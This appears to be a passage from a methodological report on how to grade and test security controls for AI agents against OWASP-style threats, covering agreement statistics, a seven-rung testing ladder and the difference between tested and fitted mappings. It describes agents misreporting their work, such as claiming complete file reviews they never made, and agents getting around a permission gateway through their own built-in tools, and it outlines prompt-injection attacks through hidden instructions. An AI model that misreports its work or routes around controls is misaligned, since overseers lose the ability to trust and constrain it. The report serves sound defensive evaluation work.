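A manager looking for relevant reading may be right to use the looser cut-off, and an engineer looking for instructions should use the stricter one. Either way, the cut-off should be reported with the number. Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any of their nine threat categories. That is false if a score of 2 counts as coverage, because OWASP's initiative averages 2.14 on the seven injection threats, so at least four of them must score 2 or more. It may be true if only a 3 counts, but a reader of the abstract can't tell which cut-off they meant.

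### Why averages mislead

Grades like "partial" and "significant" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. An average seems to avoid the cut-off because it uses every grade, but whoever calculates it has to invent those distances.

Suppose an attacker can hide instructions for an agent in four places. Two agents have these grades for protection:

| Where the attacker hides the instructions | Agent A | Agent B |
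|---|---|---|
| Email | Significant | Partial |
| Attachment | Significant | Partial |
| Database record | None | Partial |
| Web page | None | Minimal |
| Average if the grades are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Average if the grades are worth 0, 1, 2 and 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Agent B looks safer with the usual numbers. If we think reliably stopping an attack is worth much more than hindering it, we might give "significant" a 5, and then agent A looks safer. Both sets of numbers respect the order of the grades.

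An average also lets a strong grade make up for a missing one, but an attacker needs only one of the four routes. Agent A has no protection against someone who can plant text in a database record, however well it handles email. A report is more informative if it lists how many variants have each grade and names the weakest.

Nguyen and colleagues also average their scores. They rank the frameworks' maturity by a composite of average score (60%) and coverage (40%), so the ranking depends on both the assumed distances between scores and the cut-off for coverage. OWASP's average of 1.8 out of 3 looks better than it is because the scale starts at 1, so a framework with no useful guidance on any threat would still average 1.

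### Can "partial" hide anything?

A sceptic could object that "partial" is no better than a tick, because it covers both a control that stops nine variants out of ten and one that stops a single variant. In Microsoft's strict mapping of its toolkit, nine of the ten entries are "partial", so the grade alone barely distinguishes the entries.

Every "partial" verdict has to name its gap. Saha and Shukla built a tool that compares policies with controls, and when it finds only partial coverage, it lists the missing elements, such as the person responsible or the frequency of a review. A gap is specific enough if an engineer could write an attack that exploits it. For an agent, "partial: does not stop leaks through replies to customers" is useful, but "partial: sophisticated attacks may succeed" is not, because it would be true of almost any control and any threat.

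Even when a mapping names its gaps, graders must decide where "partial" ends and "covered" begins, and there is some evidence that people disagree most at that boundary. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a study of how test material leaks into AI models' training data, two coders graded documents on a scale where 1 meant partial and 2 meant full. Their agreement was 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Merging "partial" with "full" raised it to 0.56, while merging the two lowest grades raised it only to 0.49. This evidence is only suggestive, because the analysis was exploratory and on a different subject. Still, the paper sensibly concludes that the instructions should define "how much is enough" mechanically. A mapping could do this by reserving "covered" for entries where every applicable variant has the top grade.

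### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two people apply the same grading rules separately and reach different verdicts, at least one of the verdicts is wrong or the rules are unclear. The obvious measure is the percentage of verdicts on which they agree, but two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

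Suppose that Ana and Ben each give a verdict on 50 variants.

| | Ben: covered | Ben: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: covered | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: not covered | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Ana and Ben agree on 20 + 15 = 35 of the 50 variants, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Ana answers "covered" 60% of the time and Ben 50%. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "covered" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both would say "not covered" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for an expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. By a common convention, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 are "moderate", those up to 0.8 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect".

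The correction matters when nearly every verdict in a mapping is favourable. If Ana and Ben each marked 48 of the 50 variants as covered but picked different exceptions, they would agree on 46 variants, or 92%. Chance alone would produce slightly more agreement than that, so kappa would be about −0.04. They would not agree on any of the gaps, which are what a reader most needs to know about. Similarly, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, because almost every label was "correct". Such a low kappa doesn't prove that the experts were careless, since there were few unusual cases on which they could show agreement. For skewed verdicts, some researchers add a measure less sensitive to the imbalance, such as Gwet's AC2, which *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses for ratings of threats to an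 agent payment protocol.

When there are more than two grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters graded seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which give near misses the most credit. The raters had committed to quadratic weights before comparing any answers, and the paper reports all three figures. A team that chose the weights afterwards could report "substantial" instead of "moderate" agreement from the same verdicts.

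Seven items are also so few that changing one rating would have moved the weighted kappa by about 0.13. A mapping of ten entries has nearly the same problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) has it too, with 17 entries. Its comparison of experts' rankings with incident data gave a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data can't rule out chance-level agreement. Mappers can get a more meaningful kappa by calculating it from their verdicts on variants, which outnumber entries.

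### How well human mappers agree

The closest available evidence on grading controls comes from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which assessors graded security controls from 0 to 3 using a written rubric. They gave the same grade 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. They disagreed partly over controls that a project documents but doesn't enforce automatically, such as vulnerability scanning. Agent mappers will often have to grade controls like these too.

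The researchers are reassured that nearly all the differences were of one level, because differences that small have little effect on their calculations. They matter more in a mapping with a cut-off. If a grade of 2 counts as covered and a grade of 1 doesn't, a one-level difference can reverse the verdict.

More studies have measured agreement on which ATT&CK technique a piece of text describes. Annotators of reports on real attacks reached a kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), and 0.76 in *CTI2TTP* (2026). Both groups followed a protocol, and the second also trained on worked examples of difficult cases. The vendors that Virkud and colleagues studied had no common protocol and often labelled the same threat differently. The tasks differed, so the protocols may not explain the whole difference,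 but these results suggest that people can label attacks fairly consistently when they have good instructions.

Deciding whether a control stops an attack is harder than recognising the attack in a report. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, tried to find out which of 73 tasks for protecting a software supply chain mitigate which ATT&CK techniques. They used four methods:

- They joined existing crosswalks into chains.
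- They asked a language model about each pair of task and technique.
- They matched the tasks to MITRE's own list of mitigations.
- They read 106 reports on three major attacks.

Together the methods produced 4,458 different candidate links, but they barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of mappers, was 0.1. Hamer and colleagues kept only the 251 links that at least three methods had found. A team that had used just one of the methods would have published a very different table, and its readers could not have known that the other methods gave different links.

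In a 2026 update, two of the researchers separately judged 437 of the links that the original filter had rejected. They disagreed on only 26, with a kappa of 0.85. This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured agreement, because the two belonged to the same team, worked from the same descriptions and considered only links that at least two methods had already suggested. They also restored 79 of the links, so the strict filter had rejected some good ones.

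High agreement doesn't show that verdicts are correct. Two mappers who trust a vendor's documentation will agree that a feature works even if nothing in the product calls it.

### Do written rules settle the matter?

Kumar and colleagues wrote down the minimum evidence that an incident needs before they link it to an entry on OWASP's agentic list. Four of their ten rules show how this separates entries that sound alike:

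| Entry | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirected the agent |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Someone or something abused credentials, authorisation or inherited privileges |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relied too much on the agent's output and took the harmful action |

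If an agent deletes a database without any attacker's involvement, the incident can't be ASI01, however badly the agent strayed from its task. It could be ASI02 if the agent was allowed to delete databases. A mapper can apply the same rules to controls, linking a control to ASI03 only if it makes that kind of abuse harder.

The rules don't make the entries mutually exclusive. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 links to entries, an average of about 2.1 each, so a control may also belong in several rows.

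We also don't know how consistently other people would apply the rules. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so they may have accepted doubtful labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Kumar and colleagues recognise this and report no agreement statistic. To measure agreement, a team would have to hide the first mapper's verdicts from the second.

Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, are more confident about their own rules. They map OWASP's ten risks for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, to the place where someone can best address each one: the server that offers the tools, the gateway infrastructure between servers, or the protocol itself. They also rate how far a well-built control can be trusted, which MITRE's rubric doesn't do for protection. The rating depends on four questions:

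1. Can an automated test prove that the control works? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Can an attacker get round it without exploiting a bug? If not, confidence is high.
3. Does it work predictably inside the server and fail only against threats from outside? If so, confidence is medium.
4. Can an attacker get round it by rephrasing or disguising the attack, or because the model behaves unpredictably? If so, confidence is low.

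A check that rejects expired login tokens gets "high". A checksum, which shows whether a downloaded component has changed, gets "medium" because the component may have been malicious from the start. A filter for hidden instructions gets "low" because attackers can rephrase them in endless ways. Three of the ten risks get "high", four "medium" and three "low". These levels are useful because they separate controls with a small, known gap from those an attacker can bypass with different wording.

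Krakauer and Schaad tried the framework on a company's file-transfer server. The token checks worked as they expected. An attempt to label untrusted content failed because the protocol cannot recognise such labels. The case supports their ratings, but they also claim that the questions produce the same answers whoever applies them. They report no second analyst, and the case study relied on a participant in the project.

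One of their own examples is an attack that fills up the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account. Limiting the rate of requests gets "high", monitoring total use gets "medium", and setting a budget for each server gets "low" because the protocol doesn't support it. Two analysts could follow the questions perfectly and still rate this threat differently because they had different controls in mind. Mappers should therefore assign a confidence level to each link between a control and a variant, not to the entry.

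### Links that nobody reviewed

Large mappings often contain verdicts that no one reached individually. Farinha (2026) is unusually open about this in *AppSec Core*, a model of the work involved in building secure software. Farinha linked the model to 26 standards, laws and lists of weaknesses, and about half of the mapped rows inherited their link from a parent item or a section. For example, Farinha mapped 61 broad attack patterns by hand, and the narrower patterns beneath them received the same links automatically. This saves a lot of work, but a narrow pattern may need a different defence from its parent.

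Farinha wrote the manual behind the model, made the links and reviewed them, and has not measured agreement with anyone else. In a spot check of 30 links, Farinha judged 17% wrong. In another sample of 30, made by a program that matched items with similar wording, 63% were judged wrong. The exact rates are uncertain because the samples are small and Farinha graded them, but the difference is large.

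Farinha also corrected an earlier claim that the program's links agreed with published cross-references for 100% of the items in one comparison and 97.5% in another. Each item had so many links that they covered about half of the model's ten domains, and a single shared domain counted as agreement. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, agreement was still 98.2% and 97.3%, so the original results were little better than chance.

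The same shuffling test gave a better result for the links that Farinha had reviewed. Items related under an outside standard shared a main objective in 42.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% after shuffling, though more than half of the pairs still had different main objectives. A team could run this test on its own mapping by assigning its controls to entries at random. If the random version scores nearly as well as the real one, the scoring rule is too generous.

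### AI agents as mappers

Language models can compare thousands of controls and threats in the time a person needs for a few dozen, so teams will be tempted to let them fill in the table. Hamer and colleagues tested three models on 150 pairs that two researchers had already judged, and chose GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that matched the researchers' verdicts on 82% of the pairs. High agreement is easy to reach because most pairs of a task and a technique are unrelated. In the later set of 437 links, the researchers accepted only 79, so a mapper that always answered "no" would also have matched 82% of their verdicts.

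A scoring rule that doesn't penalise wrong labels can hide overclaiming. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examines a benchmark in which AI agents analyse attacks and write detection rules. The benchmark gives credit for every correct ATT&CK technique anywhere in an agent's output, including its reasoning, so an agent could get full marks by listing every technique. The paper instead scores only the techniques the agent attached to its final rule, and measures both precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that it found). By these measures, a mapping that links every control to every threat has perfect recall but very low precision.

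This work is still difficult for newer systems. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that draws up possible attacks on a system, links them to known techniques and proposes defences. The defences scored 0.68 out of 1, but the links to techniques scored only 0.29. The raters, which were also language models, agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.78. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), five models compared the same AI safety documents, and their similarity scores differed from one another and from those of human annotators.

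Models do better when they have to produce evidence. Saha and Shukla's tool retrieves relevant passages from an organisation's policies before it decides whether a control has full, partial or no coverage. Measured against experts' verdicts on 1,007 controls, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.5% for one organisation and 82.3% for another. This difference is a reason for each organisation to check a sample of its own verdicts. The tool judges only what the policies contain, so the score doesn't measure whether anyone follows them.

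Another safeguard is to let the model propose links and have something else decide whether to accept them. In *AspisAI* (2026), a program with fixed rules checks each proposed link, and researchers can run the model repeatedly to see whether the accepted links stay the same. The demonstration used an invented energy company. Fixed rules give the same proposal the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong.

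A more basic risk is that an agent reports checks it never made. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and compared their reports with records of what they had opened. The models had enough capacity to read everything, but they left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if the model had seen a single distinctive line from it. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Most of the misleading reports explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the gap.

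Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents made them open every file more often, but reports of incomplete reviews were still mostly misleading. The researchers tested only five scenarios and designed them to be demanding, so the rates may be lower on shorter or simpler tasks.

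Checking controls against a large body of code is long and tedious. A team that gives this task to an agent should compare the agent's report with the log of files it opened. If the agent never opened the code behind a control, the correct verdict is "untested", even if the agent reported otherwise.

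## What test would justify calling a threat covered?

A buyer who reads "covered" expects attacks of that kind to fail. The verdict should depend on how the team behind the mapping checked the control, which could range from only finding it in the source code to paying skilled attackers to spend a month trying to get past it. The ladder below has seven rungs, and a control gets the verdict for the highest rung it reaches without missing any beneath it.

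| Rung | What the team has shown | Strongest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exists | The product contains the control | Untested |
| 2. Connected | The agent's actions pass through the control | Untested, with a list of the actions it checks |
| 3. On as shipped | Customers receive the product with the control switched on | Untested, but on by default |
| 4. Responds | The control recognises real examples of the threat | Partial: detects the named variants |
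| 5. Prevents | Attacks on the whole agent no longer cause the harm | Partial: stopped the named attacks in a stated number of trials |
| 6. Holds up | Attackers who know about the control and adjust to it still fail | Partial: effect on ordinary work unknown |
| 7. Leaves the agent useful | The agent still does its ordinary work with the control on | Covered, for the named variants |

Each verdict applies to a single variant of a threat. An entry such as ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack is covered only if all its applicable variants reach the highest level, so few broad entries will qualify. If a control passes every test but customers have to switch it on, the verdict should name the setting, as in "covered in strict mode".

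The bottom three rungs show only that a control exists, runs and is on by default. A control can meet all three conditions without hindering an attacker, so the verdict stays "untested". *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) also distinguishes proof that a guardrail ran from proof of safety. A control that only detects attacks, like the unconnected detectors in Microsoft's toolkit, can't get past the fourth rung.

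### Which actions reach the control

The second rung is hard to reach because an agent can act by many routes, and a control may sit on only one of them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes. For example, an agent can send a request to a remote tool, start a program on its own machine, open a network connection directly, or schedule a task to run later. A simple gateway between the agent and its remote tools checks only the requests sent to those tools.

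By their analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every kind of control except one in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files and networks. A control in the kernel can monitor nearly everything, but it doesn't record the content of what a program sends. It could detect that the customer-service agent contacted an outside server, but not whether the agent sent a customer list or a weather request.

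Toyoda and colleagues' software, guardscope, predicts from a control's source code which routes the control can check. It then tests the prediction by running a fixed set of actions and comparing the control's own records with an independent record from the kernel. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter. They tested Microsoft's toolkit among other controls, and the results matched their analysis. However, the actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 are still predictions. Guardscope also doesn't test whether a control makes the right decision about the actions it checks.

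*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent is able to act without going through a control. The aiAuthZ gateway runs on a separate machine from the agent and checks whether the person behind each request has permission for it. In tests with two agent systems, Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools for files, commands and the web switched on alongside the gateway. The models used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without calling the gateway.

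Testing the gateway alone would not have exposed this problem, because a gateway can handle every request it receives correctly and still never receive the one that matters. Kodathala's remedy is for whoever deploys the agent to disable the overlapping tools. A mapping that cites such a gateway should state beside the verdict that those tools must be disabled.

### With and without the control

Before testing, the team should write down which variants it will test, how many times it will try each, and what counts as a successful attack. It should then run the same attacks with the control off and with it on. The second set of runs means little without the first, which is easy to skip because everyone already knows that the old version had no control.

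*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) provides a good example. Gore ran 23 tests on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, before and after adding four kinds of control. Each test is based on OWASP's agentic Top 10 and is scored 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail and 0.5 for a mixed result, such as when the agent reads a hidden instruction but doesn't obey it.

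| Control | Tests | Claude Code without | Claude Code with | Codex without | Codex with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 9 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Scanner for add-on skills | 6 | 58.3% | 100% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| Tool restriction | 2 | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

Claude Code passed two-thirds of its tests whether the content filter was on or off. The filter triggered in only one of the nine tests, and the model recognised many of the attacks by itself. A team that tested only with the filter on could have credited the filter with the result. If the team later changed models, the model's protection might disappear, but the mapping would still credit the filter.

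The same control can also work in one product and fail in another. Restricting tools had no effect on Codex's score, and Gore couldn't get the sandbox's network filter to run with Codex because the two competed for the same connection. A test result therefore applies only to the control in the product and version tested.

Adding a control can change an agent's behaviour even when it blocks nothing, for example by making the agent give a reason for each action. To avoid this, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes keeping the guardrails in place during unprotected runs but having them only record the actions they would have rejected. If a guardrail needs extra information from the agent, the researchers pause the run, return to the moment before the decision and query the model again with a longer form that asks for that information. The original run can then continue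 undisturbed.

The paper doesn't count violations with the guardrails on, because the guardrails reject every forbidden call by design. That reasoning is sound if the rules are correct and are applied to every relevant call. Kodathala's result is a reason to test the whole agent anyway.

### Checking that the attack happened, and what it did

An agent's own account of a test is poor evidence. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) points out that an agent may claim to have refused after it has already made the harmful call, or claim to have obeyed without changing anything. The paper's method therefore examines the tool-call log and the final state of the test environment, such as altered files or sent messages, as well as the conversation. For the customer-service agent, testers should check the outbox and the refund records.

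Testers also have to look beyond the place where they expect the harm. When Gore asked an unprotected agent called Pi to install a malicious tool server, Pi had no feature for this, so it searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A tester who inspected only Pi's settings would have missed the installation and recorded a pass.

An attack that never takes place can look like a successful defence. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* uses 4,047 recorded agent sessions, 2,822 of which included something malicious, such as a tampered tool or a poisoned file:

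| What happened in the 2,822 sessions | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The records show the attack's effect | 1,358 |
| The agent used the malicious item, but the expected effect did not appear | 462 |
| The agent never used the malicious item | 1,002 |

The researchers were studying detection and weren't trying to stop these attacks, yet fewer than half had a recorded effect. If a team testing a new filter had counted every quiet session as a success, it would have credited the filter with stopping about a thousand attacks that never began. The researchers label those sessions "dormant" and don't count them as attacks. A product team should at least report them separately.

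### A perfect score from fourteen tests

After testing the commercial agents, Gore built three of the controls into a harness, the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. Gore left out the content filter because it had caused too many problems. The harness scored 78.3% on all 23 tests and 100% on an "adjusted" measure that excludes the nine tests for the missing filter.

Gore publishes both scores and explains the difference. Whether the three remaining controls still work inside the harness is a fair question, and the adjusted score measures that, but it would mislead a buyer. The nine excluded tests include most of the attempts to redirect the agent through hidden text, and the harness scored 44.4% on those nine. Four of the other fourteen tests check that the agent can still do something legitimate, such as write a file, so the 100% score includes only ten attempts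 to make the agent do something it shouldn't.

The tests also address only ASI01 to ASI05, because Gore placed the other five entries out of scope. Gore describes them as basic probes that show whether a control works at all, not how well. A control that passes them has reached the fifth rung of the ladder for a few specific attacks.

### What zero successes in sixty trials can show

If testers attack an agent 60 times and never succeed, the true success rate could still be above zero. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect, and they have a standard way to calculate how common the side effect could still be.

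If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for larger samples the bound is approximately 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

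| Trials with no success | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Zero successes in 60 trials are therefore compatible with a success rate of about 5%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each email to the customer-service agent had a 5% chance of hijacking it, someone who sent 50 emails would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

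The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If the 60 trials were spread evenly over five variants, each variant had only 12, and the upper bound for each is 22%. A team that wants a 5% bound for every variant needs about 300 trials in total.

The formula works only if the trials are independent. Sending the same email 60 times to a model with random variation switched off amounts to one trial. Sending 60 emails that differ only in the customer's name isn't much better, because they will probably all succeed or fail together.

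The formula also works poorly for controls that follow fixed rules. On a public set of banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven harmful tool calls the agents made. The formula turns that result into an upper bound of 35% on the miss rate, which is too pessimistic for a rule that always gives the same answer to the same call. Testers would learn nothing by repeating those calls, and more by trying different ones and looking for routes that avoid the gateway.

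*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, which no formula can answer. Sixty attacks recorded as failures are weak evidence if the testers checked only for leaked data and the attacker was after refunds.

### Variants that nobody tried

The upper bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, in the same proportions. If all 60 attacks came by email, the bound doesn't apply to instructions in an attachment or a database record, and testing 6,000 emails wouldn't change that.

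The kernel-evidence study measured how much worse detection gets when attacks are unfamiliar. The researchers trained programs to tell malicious sessions from harmless ones and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a program rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. XGBoost, a common type of program, scored 0.988 when its training data included the same families of attack as the test. When the researchers removed a family from the training data and tested on that family, the average score fell to 0.850. This is still much better than guessing, but quoting 0.988 in a mapping would mislead a buyer worried about new attacks.

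The 14 of 25 OWASP categories reported as covered in the study's abstract include three that its attacks only partly represent. For each of the other 11, one example is enough to count as coverage, so a program could do well on that example and miss every other variant of the threat.

A mapping can show such gaps by labelling them separately. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that searches agents for prompt-injection weaknesses and maps the combinations it has considered. The map separates confirmed weaknesses, partial successes, failed attempts and untested combinations. He, Mitra and colleagues record where a failed attempt stalled so that testers know where to continue, and they don't treat the failure as proof of security.

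Testing with a fixed set of attacks overstates how well a control protects against people who can study it and adjust. The sixth rung therefore requires testers who know how the control works and can change their approach after each failed attempt. The verdict should include how much time and money they had, because a control that testers couldn't break in a month has stronger evidence behind it than one they couldn't break in an afternoon.

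Public benchmarks can't fill all the gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and concludes that they often test risks less deeply than the number of risks they cover suggests. It also compares the rankings of twelve models on four benchmarks and finds no evidence that the rankings agree (0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). Four benchmarks are too few to settle this, but a team shouldn't assume that an agent that resists one kind of threat will also resist another.

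The number of questions in a benchmark is no better a guide. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the 22 capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Some questions matched more than one.

| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
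| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the large question counts are partly due to generous matching. Most of the questions about hallucination come from a general knowledge test in which any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Similarly, most of the 9,502 questions that seem to test whether a model can process images, sound and other media only describe them in text.

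Other tests may cover the risks that scored zero. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and bias, and they didn't include developers' private evaluations. But a developer who cited all six benchmarks as evidence of safety would have none for five of the 22 items.

### The effect on ordinary work

An agent that refuses every request is immune to most attacks, so testers also have to record whether the agent still completes harmless tasks. Of ten agent-security benchmarks that *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) examined, only three report how many harmless tasks the agent completes with its defences on.

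Kodathala reports that, on the banking tasks, the gateway blocked one legitimate payment, to someone the customer had never paid before. Another defence, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, let two attacks succeed. Blocking one legitimate payment may be worth it to stop both attacks. But people often pay new recipients, so a bank would want to know what share of such payments the gateway would block.

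Controls can also interfere with one another. In Gore's tests, the content filter flagged the skill scanner as an attack and blocked it, so Gore had to switch the filter off except when testing the filter itself. Tests with the scanner also took about two to eight minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without it. Gore considers the delay acceptable, but some users will not, and those who switch the scanner off lose its protection.

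Testers should measure security and usefulness with the same settings. If the attack results come from a strict configuration and the results for ordinary tasks come from a lenient one, they don't show that any single configuration is both secure and useful.

### Threats that are expensive to test

Some threats can't be properly tested in a set of 60 quick trials. Testing ASI08 Cascading Failures, for example, would require several agents, realistic traffic and perhaps weeks of running time. Existing benchmarks offer little help. According to *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026), the established AgentBench and GAIA benchmarks were not built to expose errors that spread between agents or endless delegation among them.

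A team can still test part of the threat. To classify incidents, Kumar and colleagues define a cascading failure as a fault that spreads beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". The smallest example, a fault that spreads from one agent to the next, is easy to test. Suppose the customer-service agent reports its refunds to an accounting agent. Testers can put a wrong refund amount in a copy of the system and see whether the accounting agent accepts it. If it rejects the amount every time, the verdict could be "partial: stopped wrong refund amounts at the first handover in 60 of 60 trials; longer chains untested".

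A team can also limit the damage and make a claim about the limit. If the payment system refuses to pay out more than $5,000 in refunds a day, an ordinary software test can confirm that the cap holds whatever goes wrong among the agents. The mapping can then state that refund losses can't exceed $5,000 a day, which a buyer may find more useful than a judgment on whether cascades are covered. The team can also run a drill to time how long it takes to stop every agent and restore the correct records. None of the ten benchmarks in *Clawed and Dangerous* measures recovery after an attack.

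Past incidents help a team choose what to examine. The team can take a recorded cascade from Kumar and colleagues' registry and trace whether a fault could follow the same route through its own system. If it could, the team has found a gap without running a test. Otherwise the verdict is still "untested", because the analysis depends on how well the team understands the system, and a cascade may well take a route nobody had thought of.

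Threats that depend on human judgment are also hard to test. Gore placed ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation out of scope because a lone researcher can't reliably simulate being deceived by an agent. That is a good reason not to run the test, but the threat still applies to any developer who approves an agent's actions, so "untested" would be a more accurate label. A company with more staff could add a few harmful requests to the ones its employees review, without telling them which, and count how many they approve.

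## How can a reviewer tell a tested mapping from a fitted one?

A mapping is **tested** if its verdicts went through a check that could have returned a worse result, such as attacking the agent before marking a threat "covered". It is **fitted** if the team only searched its feature list for a control to place beside each threat. Reviewers usually receive only the finished table, which can show the same controls and favourable verdicts in both cases.

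Every sentence in a fitted mapping can be true. Suppose the team behind the customer-service agent writes beside ASI08 Cascading Failures that the agent logs every refund, so staff can trace an error. The agent does keep that log, but the team could have written the same sentence about an agent that passes every wrong refund straight to the accounting system. The sentence therefore doesn't help a reviewer tell a well-protected agent from a badly protected one.

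Matches are also easy to find in a large product. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of looking relevant to a threat that it does nothing to stop. A team with 20 features then has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent match (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a team with 60 has a 95% chance. *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) makes the same point about researchers who search through 20 factors for a correlation. More than half the time, they will find one that looks statistically significant even if all the correlations are due to chance.

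### Prediction, accommodation and severe tests

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence counts for less when a theory was built to fit it. A theory is said to *accommodate* a fact that was used to construct it and to *predict* a fact that was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Ronald Giere's argument that accommodated facts provide no support at all, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". By the same reasoning, the features a team already had in mind when it filled in the table could not have refuted the mapping.

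Giere's argument goes too far, as a counterexample from Colin Howson shows. Someone draws many tickets from an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets, finds that 30% of those drawn are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws are excellent evidence for this conclusion even though it was built from them.

Mayo's severity requirement is the most useful explanation of the difference for a reviewer. Under it, evidence supports a claim if it fits the claim and the procedure would probably not have produced so good a fit had the claim been false. The urn estimate meets this requirement because an urn with 70% black tickets would almost certainly have led to a different estimate.

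Her example of a procedure that fails is Immanuel Velikovsky's theory that cosmic catastrophes struck the ancient world. When a culture that otherwise kept good records had no record of a catastrophe, Velikovsky said its people had collective amnesia. That explanation works for any culture with missing records, whether or not anyone forgot anything, so it could never have exposed a mistake in the theory. Many mappings use "Staff can review the logs" in the same way. It can be listed against almost any threat, including those that do their damage long before anyone opens a log.

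*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) draws a distinction that helps explain what a fitted mapping can still support. A nineteenth-century physicist who accepted that light is a wave could calculate the wavelength of sodium light by measuring the light and dark stripes in an experiment. The measurement strongly supported that wavelength, but only for someone who already had good reason to accept the wave theory. Worrall contrasts this with creationists who say that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them. The fossils fit that account perfectly but give no reason to believe in creationism in the first place.

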